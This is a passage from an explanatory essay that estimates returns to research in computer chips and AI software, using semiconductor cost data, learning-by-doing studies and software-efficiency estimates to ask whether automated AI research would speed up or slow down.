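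Tom Davidson used the second method in the *Takeoff speeds report*, which estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to all of them. He took the narrow version of Bloom and colleagues' spending data, including the equipment makers, and extended it beyond 2015. He measured output in computing operations per dollar.

| Chips and period | r | Yearly growth of computing per dollar | Yearly growth of accumulated research spending |
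|---|---|---|---|
| All computing hardware, 1970 to 2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| All computing hardware, 2008 to 2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
| All computing hardware, 1970 to 2018 | 6.7 | 53% | 7.9% |
| Graphics chips only, 2006 to 2022 | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |

The longest period gives an r close to the 7.2 from the narrow version of effort, partly by coincidence. Davidson's measure of output grew much faster than transistor density. His measure of input also grew faster, because he adjusted spending for inflation rather than for wages, which have risen more than prices. The two differences roughly cancel. Dividing his 53 percent output growth by the baseline 6.8 percent growth in effort would give an r of nearly 8.

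For 2008 to 2018, the estimate of r depends on whether it is calculated from yearly or accumulated spending. Growth in yearly spending had slowed from about 10 percent a year at first to about 4 percent. Dividing the 23 percent growth in computing per dollar by that 4 percent would suggest an r of almost 6. Accumulated spending was still growing at 5.4 percent, which gives an r of 4.3.

The same delay would apply to a sudden increase in research. Davidson guesses that yearly spending on chip research could grow by 17 percent a year once governments and companies recognised what AI was worth. He calculates that computing per dollar would take more than ten years to reach its new, faster growth rate, because the extra research would at first be small compared with all earlier research. A much larger jump would shorten the delay. If effort had always grown by 6.8 percent a year, all research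 to date would equal about 15 years of work at the current level. Ten times as many researchers could match that in about 18 months, if λ is 1 and research needs only researchers.

Davidson takes 5.2, the figure for graphics chips, as his median estimate of r today. He says it could be higher if returns went back to their long-run level, or lower if they have worsened since the period he measured. His model also reduces r towards zero as computing per dollar approaches physical limits, although he did not investigate how close those limits are. That adjustment is important for long forecasts because an r of 5 describes doublings the industry has already achieved, and extrapolating twenty more from it assumes that physics allows them.

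### Have the returns already fallen?

If β were constant, Davidson's r should have been the same in every period, but it fell from 7.1 before 2008 to 4.3 in the decade after. Other measures of output from those slower years give even lower values. Flamm measured improvement of 17 percent a year for Intel desktop processors on general tasks, while accumulated spending grew 5.4 percent a year, which implies an r of about 3. Official microprocessor prices fell 3 percent a year after 2011, which would put r at about 0.6.

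The last figure is the only one here below 1. It is also the least reliable, because prices depend on competition as well as technology, and a few years of price data cannot show the long-run return to research. Still, the average return since 1971 was almost certainly higher than the return in the 2010s, and forecasters need the more recent figure.

Graphics chips, which matter more for AI, have improved faster. Davidson's figure of 28 percent a year comes from price and performance data collected by the research institute Epoch AI. More recently, Epoch AI found that the inflation-adjusted performance per dollar of AI chips rose by about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. As a continuous rate, that is 40 percent. If industry-wide research effort was growing by about 8 percent a year, r was again about 5.

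The whole industry's research may not be the right comparison. Nvidia's research spending grew by 14 percent a year from 2005 to 2021, according to Davidson, two to three times as fast as the industry's. Dividing the 28 percent growth for graphics chips by Nvidia's 14 percent gives an r of only 2. This repeats the mistake of using Intel's figures for the 1970s, since Nvidia relies on manufacturing advances that TSMC and the equipment makers pay for. But the industry-wide total is too broad, because it includes research on memory, phones and cars. Davidson suggests that research aimed at AI chips matters more over short periods, when companies are adapting existing technology to AI, and that the broader total matters more over long periods, when progress requires new kinds of hardware.

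Some of the recent gains may also be hard to repeat. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes how Nvidia added circuits for AI calculations and units that work with shorter, less precise numbers. It calls this kind of specialisation a way to keep improving performance "at least temporarily". A designer can replace 32-bit numbers with 16-bit ones and perhaps go a few steps further, but eventually the numbers are too short to be useful. An r estimated while the industry is making these changes will overstate the r it can sustain afterwards.

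An r of 3 to 5 seems a reasonable estimate for chip hardware in the 2020s. This is lower than the 7 Davidson found for the years before 2008, but still well above 1.

### Are the ideas harder to find, or is something else wrong?

All of these estimates attribute the fall in research productivity to β, the growing difficulty of the problems. Several writers accept the fall but dispute the cause. In a review for the OECD, Matt Clancy found considerable agreement about what the data show, despite intense debate. The blog post *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It’s Not Ideas* challenges the assumption that the decline comes from the nature of ideas themselves.

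Bloom and colleagues mention two other possible causes. Established companies may spend more of their research money on protecting their market position, and governments may have cut the basic research that companies build on. Either would lower measured productivity even if improvements in chips had not become harder to find.

If this is part of the explanation, β is smaller than 0.2 and r is higher than 5. But AI researchers might not get these higher returns, because companies would still decide what the AI systems worked on. A company that pays engineers to file defensive patents could have AI systems file many more. Replacing human researchers with AI would also not restore public funding for basic research, although it might make such research cheaper.

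The argument about talent applies more directly to machines. Suppose that λ is 0.75 for human researchers, in which case the chip trends imply a β of 0.146. Suppose also that less able recruits account for half of the gap between 0.75 and 1, as Ekerdt and Wu's estimate suggests. Then λ would be 0.875 for identical copies of an AI system, and their r would be about 6, compared with 5.1 for humans.

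Even this modest increase is probably too large for chips, because dividing spending by wages has already removed some of the effect, and adjusting λ as well would count that part twice. But the decline in research productivity does not depend on measuring research effort by spending. It was still 6 percent a year when Bloom and colleagues counted the scientists in American manufacturing firms directly.

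Both objections weaken the claim that ideas are getting harder to find and strengthen the argument for acceleration, because they imply that the problems themselves have become harder more slowly than the data suggest. The difference hardly matters for chips, since r is far above 1 anyway. But for a technology whose measured r is just below 1, a small correction could change the forecast from slowing to accelerating progress.

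### Are chips the right technology to compare with?

Bloom and colleagues calculated β for several other technologies. With λ set to 1, r is simply 1/β:

| Case | β | r |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.2 | 5 |
| Listed American firms, over three decades | 0.9 to 1.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Cotton yields | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Whole American economy | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Soybean yields | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Wheat yields | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
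| Corn yields | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 |

The ranges for crops depend on whether the economists count research on pests and weeds as well as research on seeds. The range for firms depends on whether they measure a firm's progress by sales, stock-market value, employment or sales per worker. The table leaves out one result for cotton. When the economists included research on pests and weeds, research productivity for cotton rose, which makes β negative.

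Only chips are clearly above the dividing line. A forecaster who weighted every row equally would expect progress to slow after automation, which is the opposite of Shulman's conclusion. The choice of reference class therefore matters far more than whether the forecaster uses the narrow or broad version of the chip data.

Chips may be a misleading base rate because analysts know about Moore's law for being one of the most successful technological trends in history. A technology that improves a million-fold is likely to have had unusually high returns to research, and high returns attract research money, which makes the technology even more prominent. The estimate for chips could still be right, but another technology, picked without knowing how it will turn out, would probably have a lower r.

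Bloom and colleagues could only use technologies with good records of both research effort and results, but they did not pick them for success. Their 2018 presentation lists others they dropped because they could not measure the research behind them, including the internal combustion engine, the speed of aircraft, the efficiency of solar panels and the price of sequencing a human genome. Sequencing has become cheaper extremely quickly, so chips may not be the only technology with a high r. Aircraft speed, which they suggest may have a large β, would probably have had an r closer to that of crops.

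The other rows also have weaknesses. Crop yields only about doubled between 1960 and 2015, so those estimates rest on one doubling, while the chip estimate rests on 21. Average yields also depend on the weather and farmers' choices. The figures for firms come from companies that survived for decades, and the economists left out any decade in which a firm shrank. A firm can also increase its sales without new ideas by taking customers from a competitor.

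The economy-wide figure has the advantage of including failures as well as successes. But it measures total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment. Doubling that would be a far greater achievement than doubling transistor density, because farming, construction, medicine and everything else would have to improve together. As the example of transistor width showed, r depends on the quantity being doubled, so the 0.3 for the economy and the 5 for chips are not directly comparable.

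The table has no row for medical research because life expectancy rises by a fairly constant number of years per decade, not a constant percentage. But the medical data do show that β can change over a field's lifetime. The years of life saved per published cancer trial increased from 1975 until the mid-1980s and then fell steeply, from more than eight years per 100,000 people in 1985 to just over one in 2006. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some fields ideas become easier to find at first and harder later. Forecasts for AI could therefore be too pessimistic if they rely on comparison with a mature industry, or too optimistic if they extrapolate from AI's early years.

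The best reason to prefer chips is that computing per dollar measures how many AI researchers a budget can run. Higher corn yields do not add to plant-breeding research in this way. Software efficiency also affects the number of AI researchers, since a developer who needs half as much computing power for each one can run twice as many. This puts chips and AI software on the same scale, unlike corn or the whole economy, but it does not show that they have the same β. Transistors could keep shrinking for fifty years because the early ones were enormous compared with atoms, and nobody knows whether today's training algorithms have as much room for improvement.

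The chip data therefore give some reason to think that r can be well above 1 for a technology of this kind, but one successful technology is not enough reason to expect a value of 5 for another. Before seeing any software data, a forecaster could reasonably consider anything from about 0.5 to 5. That range includes values above and below 1, and direct measurements of AI software should count for much more than the chip figure in judging which is more likely.

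## How much of the progress in chips came from factories, tools and production?

The value of r is about 5 if research is credited with all of the improvement in chips since 1971. But over the same decades, chipmakers also built more expensive factories, bought better machines and gained experience from producing chips in enormous numbers. Because these contributed too, the return to researchers' labour alone is lower, at about 3 based on American cost figures. This lower return is the relevant one for automated research, which would multiply only the researchers.

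### How chipmakers bring out a new generation

Manufacturers develop a process, the long sequence of steps that will produce smaller transistors, while chip companies design circuits to suit it. The consultancy International Business Strategies estimated that a fairly large chip in the "2-nanometre" generation costs $725 million to design, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. That includes about $314 million for software and $154 million for verification, which means checking the design for mistakes before manufacture. People do both jobs at computers, so AI could plausibly take over most of this work. TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* notes that the estimate is for a company with no earlier designs to reuse. Many companies would therefore pay less.

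The finished design becomes a set of masks, which are plates that carry the circuit pattern. A lithography machine uses light to project the pattern from a mask onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive chemicals. The fab repeats this process dozens of times before the circuit is complete (VerWey 2024, *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*).

A wafer therefore spends weeks in the fab, and engineers cannot fully test a change to the process until it comes out. If each round of trial wafers takes ten weeks, a team can run about five rounds a year, each building on the last. With a hundred times as many engineers, the team could try more changes in each round and choose them more carefully, but it would still get only about five rounds. Software researchers don't have to wait for wafers, though their experiments need computing power.

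Irwin and Klenow (1994) report in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* that as many as 90 percent of a manufacturer's chips can be faulty at first, and that the failure rate can fall below 10 percent as the manufacturer gains experience. If the yield, the share of chips that work, rises from 10 to 90 percent, each working chip costs a ninth as much, without any change to the design. Yield problems accounted for roughly 80 percent of the cost of one common memory chip in 1982.

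### The rising cost of fabs

Most of the money goes to volume production. IBS estimated that a 2-nanometre fab that can process 50,000 wafers a month costs about $28 billion, compared with $20 billion for a 3-nanometre fab of the same capacity, as SemiMedia reported in *IBS* (2023). One such fab costs almost 60 percent of what all American makers of semiconductors and other electronic components spent on research in 2021. TechSpot attributes the $8 billion difference to the larger number of advanced lithography machines that the newer generation needs. BCG's *Navigating the Semiconductor Manufacturing Costs* adds that the buildings must also be larger, because newer chips have more layers and need more equipment.

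IBS also estimated that a finished 2-nanometre wafer would cost $30,000, 50% more than a 3-nanometre one. These estimates come from one consultancy and may be high. IBS estimated that Apple's 3-nanometre phone chip cost about $50, but *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab* (Tom's Hardware) calculates that a wafer holds about 586 of these chips, which gives about $40 each at a realistic yield.

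More expensive wafers cancel part of the savings from smaller transistors. If a new generation halves the area of a transistor but makes wafers 50 percent more expensive, the cost of a transistor falls by a quarter instead of a half. Wafer costs were less of a problem while manufacturers kept moving to larger wafers. From 1983 to 1998 the cost of processing a given area of silicon rose 5.5 percent a year, according to Flamm, and the cost per area of working chips rose more slowly because yields were rising. Manufacturers last moved to a larger size around 2002. The industry expected the next move at the generation Intel introduced in 2012, but it had not happened by 2020.

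Bloom and colleagues' measure of research effort does not include the cost of production fabs. This can inflate the returns to research if progress is measured by transistor density, which doesn't reflect that cost. Computing per dollar already takes it into account, because the price of a chip has to cover the cost of the fab.

### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

The machines inside the fab can take decades to develop. Printing smaller circuit patterns requires light of a shorter wavelength, and by the 1980s engineers knew that the deep ultraviolet light they expected to use would eventually reach its limits. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which replaced deep ultraviolet for the most advanced chips, took almost 40 years to go from the first experiments to a product.

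VerWey traces the work to 1981, when American researchers began to test whether soft X-rays could form images, for use in microscopes and telescopes. Hiroo Kinoshita, of the Japanese telephone company NTT, began to consider using them to make chips in 1984. He presented his first results in 1986, to an audience that did not seem to believe him. That year, reviewers for the American government rejected the premise of a similar proposal from AT&T's Bell Laboratories, because they thought chips would never need features as small as a tenth of a micron. American national laboratories took up the research, and in 1992 Intel approved $200 million for its own programme.

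ASML, the Dutch company that is now the only supplier of EUV machines, started its EUV programme in 1997. In *Making EUV*, published by ASML, Hofman (2022) says the company shipped prototypes in 2006 and a pre-production machine in 2010. Jos Benschop, who set up the programme, had once expected volume production in 2006, but the first product with EUV-made chips, a Samsung phone, went on sale in 2019.

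More or better researchers could probably have shortened the early years, when the main obstacles were disbelief and a lack of money. The later delays had more to do with hardware. The light source fires a laser at 50,000 droplets of tin a second, hitting each one twice, to create a plasma that gives off EUV light. To expose 125 wafers an hour, the source needed 250 watts of power, and the team had many setbacks before it reached that level. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the engineers also had to put the light path in a vacuum, use mirrors instead of lenses, and find materials that would not release gas. Better theory would have made some prototypes unnecessary, but engineers would still have had to build and test the rest.

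Chipmakers then had to learn how to use the machines. According to Benschop, this took another one or two generations of chips, because they had to adapt the masks, light-sensitive chemicals and design software, and changing one affected the others.

Producing more of the machines is slow too. VerWey describes a 180-tonne tool with 100,000 parts from 5,000 suppliers, at a reported price of $350 million in 2023. That is probably the price of the newest type, which BCG expected to cost about twice as much as earlier machines, priced at more than $150 million. In 2022, ASML's biggest challenge was increasing production from 40 machines a year to about 60, and Hofman reports that the main difficulty was its suppliers' capacity. Suddenly having many more AI researchers would not have removed that limit quickly.

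The long delay also affects the estimate of r. Companies were paying for EUV research long before 2014, when Bloom and colleagues' data end, but it produced no commercial chips until 2019. Earlier lithography techniques probably reached the market faster, and if so, the estimate is slightly too low.

### Toolmakers and shared timetables

Pillai's *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry* treats processor progress as the repeated adoption of better production equipment. In the model, a chipmaker's main decision is when to buy the next generation of equipment from toolmakers.

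The machines got better because toolmakers did research, so this doesn't mean that research mattered less. The 18-fold rise in research effort already covers much of that work, since the total includes equipment makers, but it leaves out the cost of building a copy of each machine for every production line.

A new generation of chips depends on many suppliers, so its arrival date depends on the slowest of them. Flamm describes how Moore's prediction became an informal timetable for the makers of materials, optics, factory equipment and design software, and later a formal one, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which grew out of SEMATECH's American roadmap.

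Intel's history suggests that the industry used to take three years per generation partly because chipmakers had to coordinate with their suppliers. Memory chips had driven the development of Intel's manufacturing technology until it left that business in 1985, and by 1991 it was three years behind the leading memory makers. It then adopted a new generation every two years while the rest of the industry took three, and it caught up in 1997. Intel could do this partly because other companies had already put each generation into production, whereas a company at the frontier would have had to wait for its suppliers.

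The industry published the final, incomplete edition of its formal roadmap in 2012, and Intel and others reportedly withdrew around that time.

The r of 5 therefore describes what happened when research grew across all these fields together. AI that made chip designers twice as productive without helping the chemists and lens makers might lead to better designs for the existing manufacturing generation, but it would not make the next generation arrive sooner.

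### Learning by doing

Production volume is a rival explanation for falling costs. Manufacturers get better at making a chip by making more of it, which economists call learning by doing. Engineers use the results of each batch to adjust the process, so yields rise and costs fall.

People in the chip industry used to quote a rule that unit costs fall by 28 percent each time cumulative output doubles. Irwin and Klenow traced the figure to a government calculation that compared average chip prices with output from 1964 to 1975 and ignored everything else that affected prices. For a better estimate, they used quarterly shipments by 32 companies of seven successive generations of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, from 1974 to 1992. They had no data on costs, so they inferred them from prices and each company's market share, using a model of how the companies competed. They estimated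 that costs fell by an average of 20 percent per doubling of cumulative output, with a range of 10 to 27 percent across generations.

That is a large effect, but it cannot explain all of the progress in chips. If cost falls 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative output, a million-fold fall would take 62 doublings. At 28 percent it would take 42, which is more than a four-trillion-fold rise in the total number of chips produced.

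Experience with one generation also did little to reduce the cost of the next. Irwin and Klenow found weak evidence that it helped in two of the seven generations, and none in the others. Learning by doing can make a given memory chip much cheaper over a few years, but manufacturers have to do most of that learning again for its successor. The long-run trend therefore depends mainly on the research and new equipment that make the next generation possible.

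The 20 percent figure may be too high. Prices, output and time all move together over a chip's life, so the effect of learning is hard to isolate. An earlier study that Irwin and Klenow cite found no significant learning for DRAM after controlling for time and current output. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a later study of the same industry, found smaller effects after accounting for companies making several products at once. It also found that learning was strongest early in a product's life.

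Part of what looks like learning from production volume may be research. Irwin and Klenow had no data on research that companies did after production began, and they note that managers may have to monitor production closely for learning to happen. They quote IBM engineers who regularly compared the causes of faulty memory chips at plants in Germany and the United States, and quickly copied any improvement from one plant to the other. AI systems could do much of this analysis and might learn more from each wafer than people do, but they would still need someone to process the wafers.

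The effect of learning by doing on r again depends on how progress is measured. A chip from a low-yield production line has as many transistors as one from a high-yield line, so the r of 5.1 for transistor density is largely unaffected. Estimates based on computing per dollar include the effect, so they count some gains from production as gains from research.

### The return to researchers alone

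Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a power. For research it would be

S = L^θ × K^(1−θ)

S is research effort as before, L is the researchers' labour, and K is everything else the research uses, such as equipment and materials. The exponent θ (theta) is labour's share and lies between 0 and 1. Doubling both L and K doubles S, while doubling only L multiplies S by 2^θ.

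Suppose labour's share, θ, is one half. Doubling the researchers while K stays fixed then raises research effort by 41 percent, which is half a doubling. Each doubling of researchers therefore produces half as many doublings of the technology, so the return to labour alone is about 2.6, compared with an r of 5.1. In general, the return to labour alone is θ × r, which falls below 1 when θ is less than about a fifth.

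One half and one fifth are only illustrations, but θ can be estimated from real data. If the function is right, a company that minimises its costs will spend on each input in proportion to its exponent, so labour's share of research costs estimates θ. Labour made up 66 percent of chipmakers' research costs in 2021, according to a survey published by the American government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). The share was 58 percent at makers of chip machinery, according to NCSES's *R&D Performance and Funding Sources*.

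Labour's share falls from 66 to about 62 percent if we count purchases of new equipment and buildings instead of depreciation, the value that equipment loses each year. The survey's research figures include depreciation but exclude those purchases. Chipmakers spent $5.0 billion on them in 2021. Depreciation on the research that chipmakers paid for themselves was $2.4 billion, according to NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for and performed by the company*.

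Research labour also includes technicians, whose work is partly physical. They make up 11 percent of research staff at chipmakers and 43 percent at machinery makers. The other 57 percent at machinery makers are researchers and their managers, who would account for about 33 percent of research costs if all research staff earned the same. Their actual share is probably higher, because researchers usually earn more than technicians.

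The table shows the return to labour for each of these shares, using the long-run r of 5.1 and an r of 3, the low end of the range for the 2020s.

| Labour's share of research input | Return to labour if r is 5.1 | Return to labour if r is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 66% (chipmakers) | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 62% (chipmakers, counting equipment purchases) | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 58% (machinery makers) | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 50% (illustration) | 2.6 | 1.5 |
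| 33% (machinery makers, researchers only) | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 20% (illustration) | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The return stays above 1 for all the measured shares, except when the strictest share is combined with the lower r, which puts it almost exactly at 1. The figures are for one country in one year, and labour's share may have been different in the 1970s.

The blog Nintil suspects that much chip research spending goes on capital, but points out that Bloom and colleagues account for laboratory equipment. Their measure of research effort starts from whole research budgets, which include spending on instruments and materials. Equipment used in research therefore did not make researchers look more productive than they were.

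The reply works if an r of 5 is the return to total research spending, because doubling the whole budget can buy more equipment as well as more researchers. AI that replaces researchers doubles only the part spent on labour, so the return has to be multiplied by labour's share of the budget.

The reply doesn't cover production either, which may have contributed to progress through learning by doing. American chipmakers spend 20 percent of their revenue on research, according to NCSES, so research labour takes about 13 percent of revenue. With an r of 5.1, the return to research labour would be only 0.7 if all revenue counted as an input to progress and had grown about as fast as research spending. Counting all revenue is far too strict, because most of it pays for copies of existing chips or goes to profit. For the return to fall below 1, almost 60 percent of the revenue not spent on research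 would have to count, which is very unlikely given how little experience carries over between chip generations. With an r of 3, a quarter would be enough, which is harder to rule out.

A Cobb-Douglas function may also overstate how much extra researchers can achieve with fixed equipment. It sets the elasticity of substitution at 1, so extra researchers can always make up for missing equipment. In chip research, wafers spend weeks in the fab, which suggests a lower value, at least in the short run. If the elasticity were 0.5 and labour's share started at 62 percent, even an unlimited number of researchers could raise research effort to only about 2.6 times its original level. The *Takeoff speeds report* models a similar limit for the whole economy, where unlimited thinking by AI raises output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay the same.

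But equipment would not stay fixed for long. If AI made researchers cheap and plentiful, chip companies would have good reason to buy more test equipment and run more trial wafers, and over a decade their suppliers could expand to meet the demand. A return of about 3, or less if researchers can't easily substitute for equipment, is therefore more realistic for the first few years of automated chip research. The return could later move back towards the figure for research spending as a whole, but only as fast as companies could build the machines.

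## Are returns to research as high in AI software as in chips?

Returns to research are probably lower in AI software than in chips. Most estimates of r for AI software lie between 1 and 2, compared with about 5 for chips. Those estimates attribute all of the progress to researchers, including any that came from more computing power for experiments. When computing power is counted as an input too, r for AI software falls to about 1. The software figures are all much less certain than the chip figure, because nobody can count software progress the way engineers count transistors.

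### Measuring progress in software

To measure the efficiency of AI software, researchers choose a fixed result, such as a score on a test, and track how much computing power it takes to reach it. If this year's methods need half as much as last year's, software efficiency has doubled. They usually measure research effort by counting the people who publish papers in the field.

In an early measurement reported by Forethought, OpenAI found that training an image-recognition system to a given standard took one forty-fourth as much computing power in 2019 as in 2012, which means that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Epoch AI later estimated that efficiency for language models doubled every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they cover pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text,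 and largely leave out post-training, the later refinement that has become a major source of improvement.

Training efficiency is also not quite the right measure for Shulman's argument. The number of AI researchers a developer can run depends on the cost of running a model, and a model that is cheaper to train is not always cheaper to run. In image recognition, training and running efficiency improved at almost the same pace, with running efficiency doubling every 15 months from 2012 to 2017. That is reassuring, but Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows whether the two kinds of efficiency have similar returns to research in AI generally.

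### Estimates for five kinds of software

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five kinds of software. Computer vision and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) are branches of AI. The other three are a chess program, logic solvers (which work out whether a set of conditions can all be true at once), and linear programming (which finds the best way to allocate limited resources).

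| Software | Growth in efficiency | Central estimate of r | 90% range | Simple ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Doubled every 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Doubled every 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Logic solvers, 1997–2018 | Doubled every 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 | 4.2 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Doubled every 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 | 1.5 |
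| Chess (Stockfish), 2013–2024 | 55% a year | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 | 2.4 |

The range for chess is calculated from the published standard error.

For every field except chess, the economists had only an average rate of improvement over the whole period. They estimated r from that average and the yearly number of authors publishing on the subject, using Bayesian statistics, which start from a range of possible values and narrow it as data come in. Their starting range for r ran from 0.03 to 37, with a middle value of 1. The single average narrowed that range a great deal, but it isn't enough to test whether the idea production function describes the field at all. If it doesn't, the ranges in the table are too narrow.

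The estimate for logic solvers deserves the least weight, although it is the closest to the one for chips. Its doubling time is based on a study that concluded that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues converted that conclusion into a doubling time by assuming that hardware doubled every two years, as in Moore's law. The estimate therefore depends partly on the assumed rate of progress in chips, so it is not independent evidence that returns in software can match those in chips.

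Computer vision is more relevant to today's AI. It shows how software can improve faster than chips yet have a lower r, because its research field grew much faster. Efficiency in computer vision grew at a continuous rate of about 92 percent a year, compared with 35 percent for transistor density. But the simple ratio of 1.45 implies that the number of authors grew by about 64 percent a year, more than nine times as fast as chip research effort.

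Growth of 64 percent a year means almost 600 times as many authors after ten years. The economists counted papers about both computer vision and deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks. Very few people worked on that combination in 2012, so the count started from a small base, as Intel's research budget did in 1971. If computer vision also benefited from older, slower-growing fields, such as statistics and optimisation, the count overstates the growth of effort and r is too low. For r to be 5, the relevant effort must have grown only about sixfold in ten years. A count that included everything deep learning drew on might have grown that slowly, but most of the people in it were not trying to improve computer vision.

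However, a future approach to AI could have a lower r than the approaches in the table, because AI researchers study the methods that worked, just as forecasters remember Moore's law. Forethought cites a study of algorithms of all kinds which found that, for very large problems, nearly half of the algorithm families had hardly improved over several decades. About a quarter had doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter had doubled more than once a year.

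### Why dividing growth rates can mislead

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the survey, gives most weight to chess because it has the best data. Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose developers publish its playing strength after each update, which gives 255 observations of progress. Erdil and colleagues converted gains in rating points into equivalent gains in computing power, with about 99 points equivalent to one doubling. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran each day to check whether proposed changes made the program stronger.

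Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, but a statistical model fitted to the whole history gives 0.8, slightly below 1.

The simple ratio works for chips because their growth was steady, but Stockfish's growth had not yet become steady. With an r of 0.8 and tests growing 23 percent a year, its efficiency would eventually grow by only about 19 percent a year. In the fitted model, much of the observed 55 percent growth therefore comes from early gains that would fade as the program improved, whereas using the simple ratio assumes those gains would continue. The model also allows for occasional jumps, such as the one in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to judge positions.

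This is the main reason Erdil and colleagues prefer statistical models when there are enough data. They can also use the models to measure uncertainty and test whether research effort affected progress. They found modest evidence that it did in chess. When they reanalysed Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole American economy, they estimated r at 0.25, close to the original estimate, but could not rule out that the measured research effort had no effect on productivity. Effort and productivity had risen so smoothly together that 67 years of data were about as useful as three for separating λ from β.

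Erdil and colleagues say that similar doubts apply to the other cases in Bloom and colleagues' study, which include chips. The statistical criticism is fair, but it is hard to believe that chips would have improved a million-fold without the engineers. Because chips improved smoothly, r is easy to calculate, but it is difficult to prove that research caused the improvement. Its effect is a little easier to detect in chess, where progress was uneven.

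Even chess doesn't cleanly measure the return to researchers. Tests are experiments that run on computers, so an r of 0.8 is closer to the return to experimentation than to the return to thinking. Developers may also run more tests when they have promising ideas, in which case some of the apparent effect of testing comes from the ideas. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to separate the two effects but did not find one.

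### Adjusting the estimates for automated AI research

In their Forethought report, Eth and Davidson consider what these estimates imply if AI systems do all of the research. They put r at roughly 1 to 4 based on the historical evidence, and at 0.5 to 2 if computing power stays fixed, so they think accelerating progress is plausible but not certain.

They start from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and add that preliminary work at Epoch AI suggested a value at least as high for language models. Later estimates agree. Chan and colleagues report that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three branches of AI. The highest was for language models, with a 90 percent range of about 1.1 to 3.2. The ranges for computer vision and reinforcement learning both extended below 1.

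The argument for higher values is that these leave out some of the progress. Eth and Davidson estimate that efficiency doubles about every six months, a compromise between eight months for training language models and four months for running them. Using six months instead of eight is a modest and reasonable correction. If the growth rate of research effort is unchanged, it raises r by a third, so an estimate of 1.9 becomes about 2.5.

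It still leaves out new abilities. A model that can do something no earlier model could do may help a research team more than a cheaper version of the old one. Eth and Davidson count an improvement in ability as a doubling if it adds as much useful thinking as doubling efficiency would. This definition is sensible, but nobody knows how to measure it. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one brilliant one. The correction should probably be upwards, but its size is a guess, so the upper figure of 4 depends heavily on judgment.

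The reduction for fixed computing power affects the conclusion most. Researchers' computers improved while they made the progress in the table, and the author counts don't measure that improvement. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas. An AI company with a fixed stock of chips would not have the benefit of improving hardware.

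Lowering the range from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2 halves r. In the Cobb-Douglas function from the chip calculation, this happens when labour accounts for half of the research input. AI developers appear to spend more than half of their research budgets on computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour's share is a third, the range becomes 0.3 to 1.3, most of which is below the dividing line.

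That calculation assumes that extra computing power contributed to the historical estimates and that better software doesn't reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If a more efficient training method also lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips, a fixed stock of chips slows them less, and halving may be closer to the truth or even too pessimistic.

Forethought's later report, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, has r fall over time as software approaches the limits of what any program could do with a given amount of computing power. Davidson's earlier model has r fall in a similar way for chips.

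### A calculation from inside an AI company

Ho and Whitfill do not think their estimates can settle the question. In 2025 they argued that the debate over a software intelligence explosion rested on weak data and doubtful models, and that experiments were the best way to make progress.

Ideas that move between fields are a particular concern when counting research effort. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a neural network. This technique owes a great deal to computer vision research. Counting only papers on language would miss that work, while counting every computer vision paper would include many that had nothing to do with language. Counting only the staff of AI companies leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, so including it would lower the measured growth in research effort and raise the estimate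 of r, the returns to research.

Their output measure was also weak. It was an average rate of improvement, which they had to assume was constant, although models that reason at length before answering may have sped progress up. Some of the results are also hard to believe. Chan and colleagues report an average λ of 1.4 across the three branches of AI, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers immediately makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually expect the speed to less than double. As with chips, the estimate of r is more reliable than the estimate of λ.

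Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate from the resources of one company, OpenAI, after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. It treats research effort as a combination of staff and computing power, each weighted by its share of spending. The continuous growth rates per year were:

- 1.1 for software efficiency, which means that it tripled each year
- 0.85 for staff, or a little more than a doubling
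- 1.3 for computing power, or somewhat less than a quadrupling

Computing power makes up an estimated two thirds of AI research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries, which makes computing's share 59 percent. Counting only research staff, and including the stock they receive as pay, raises that share to about 75 percent. The two-thirds estimate is the midpoint of these two figures.

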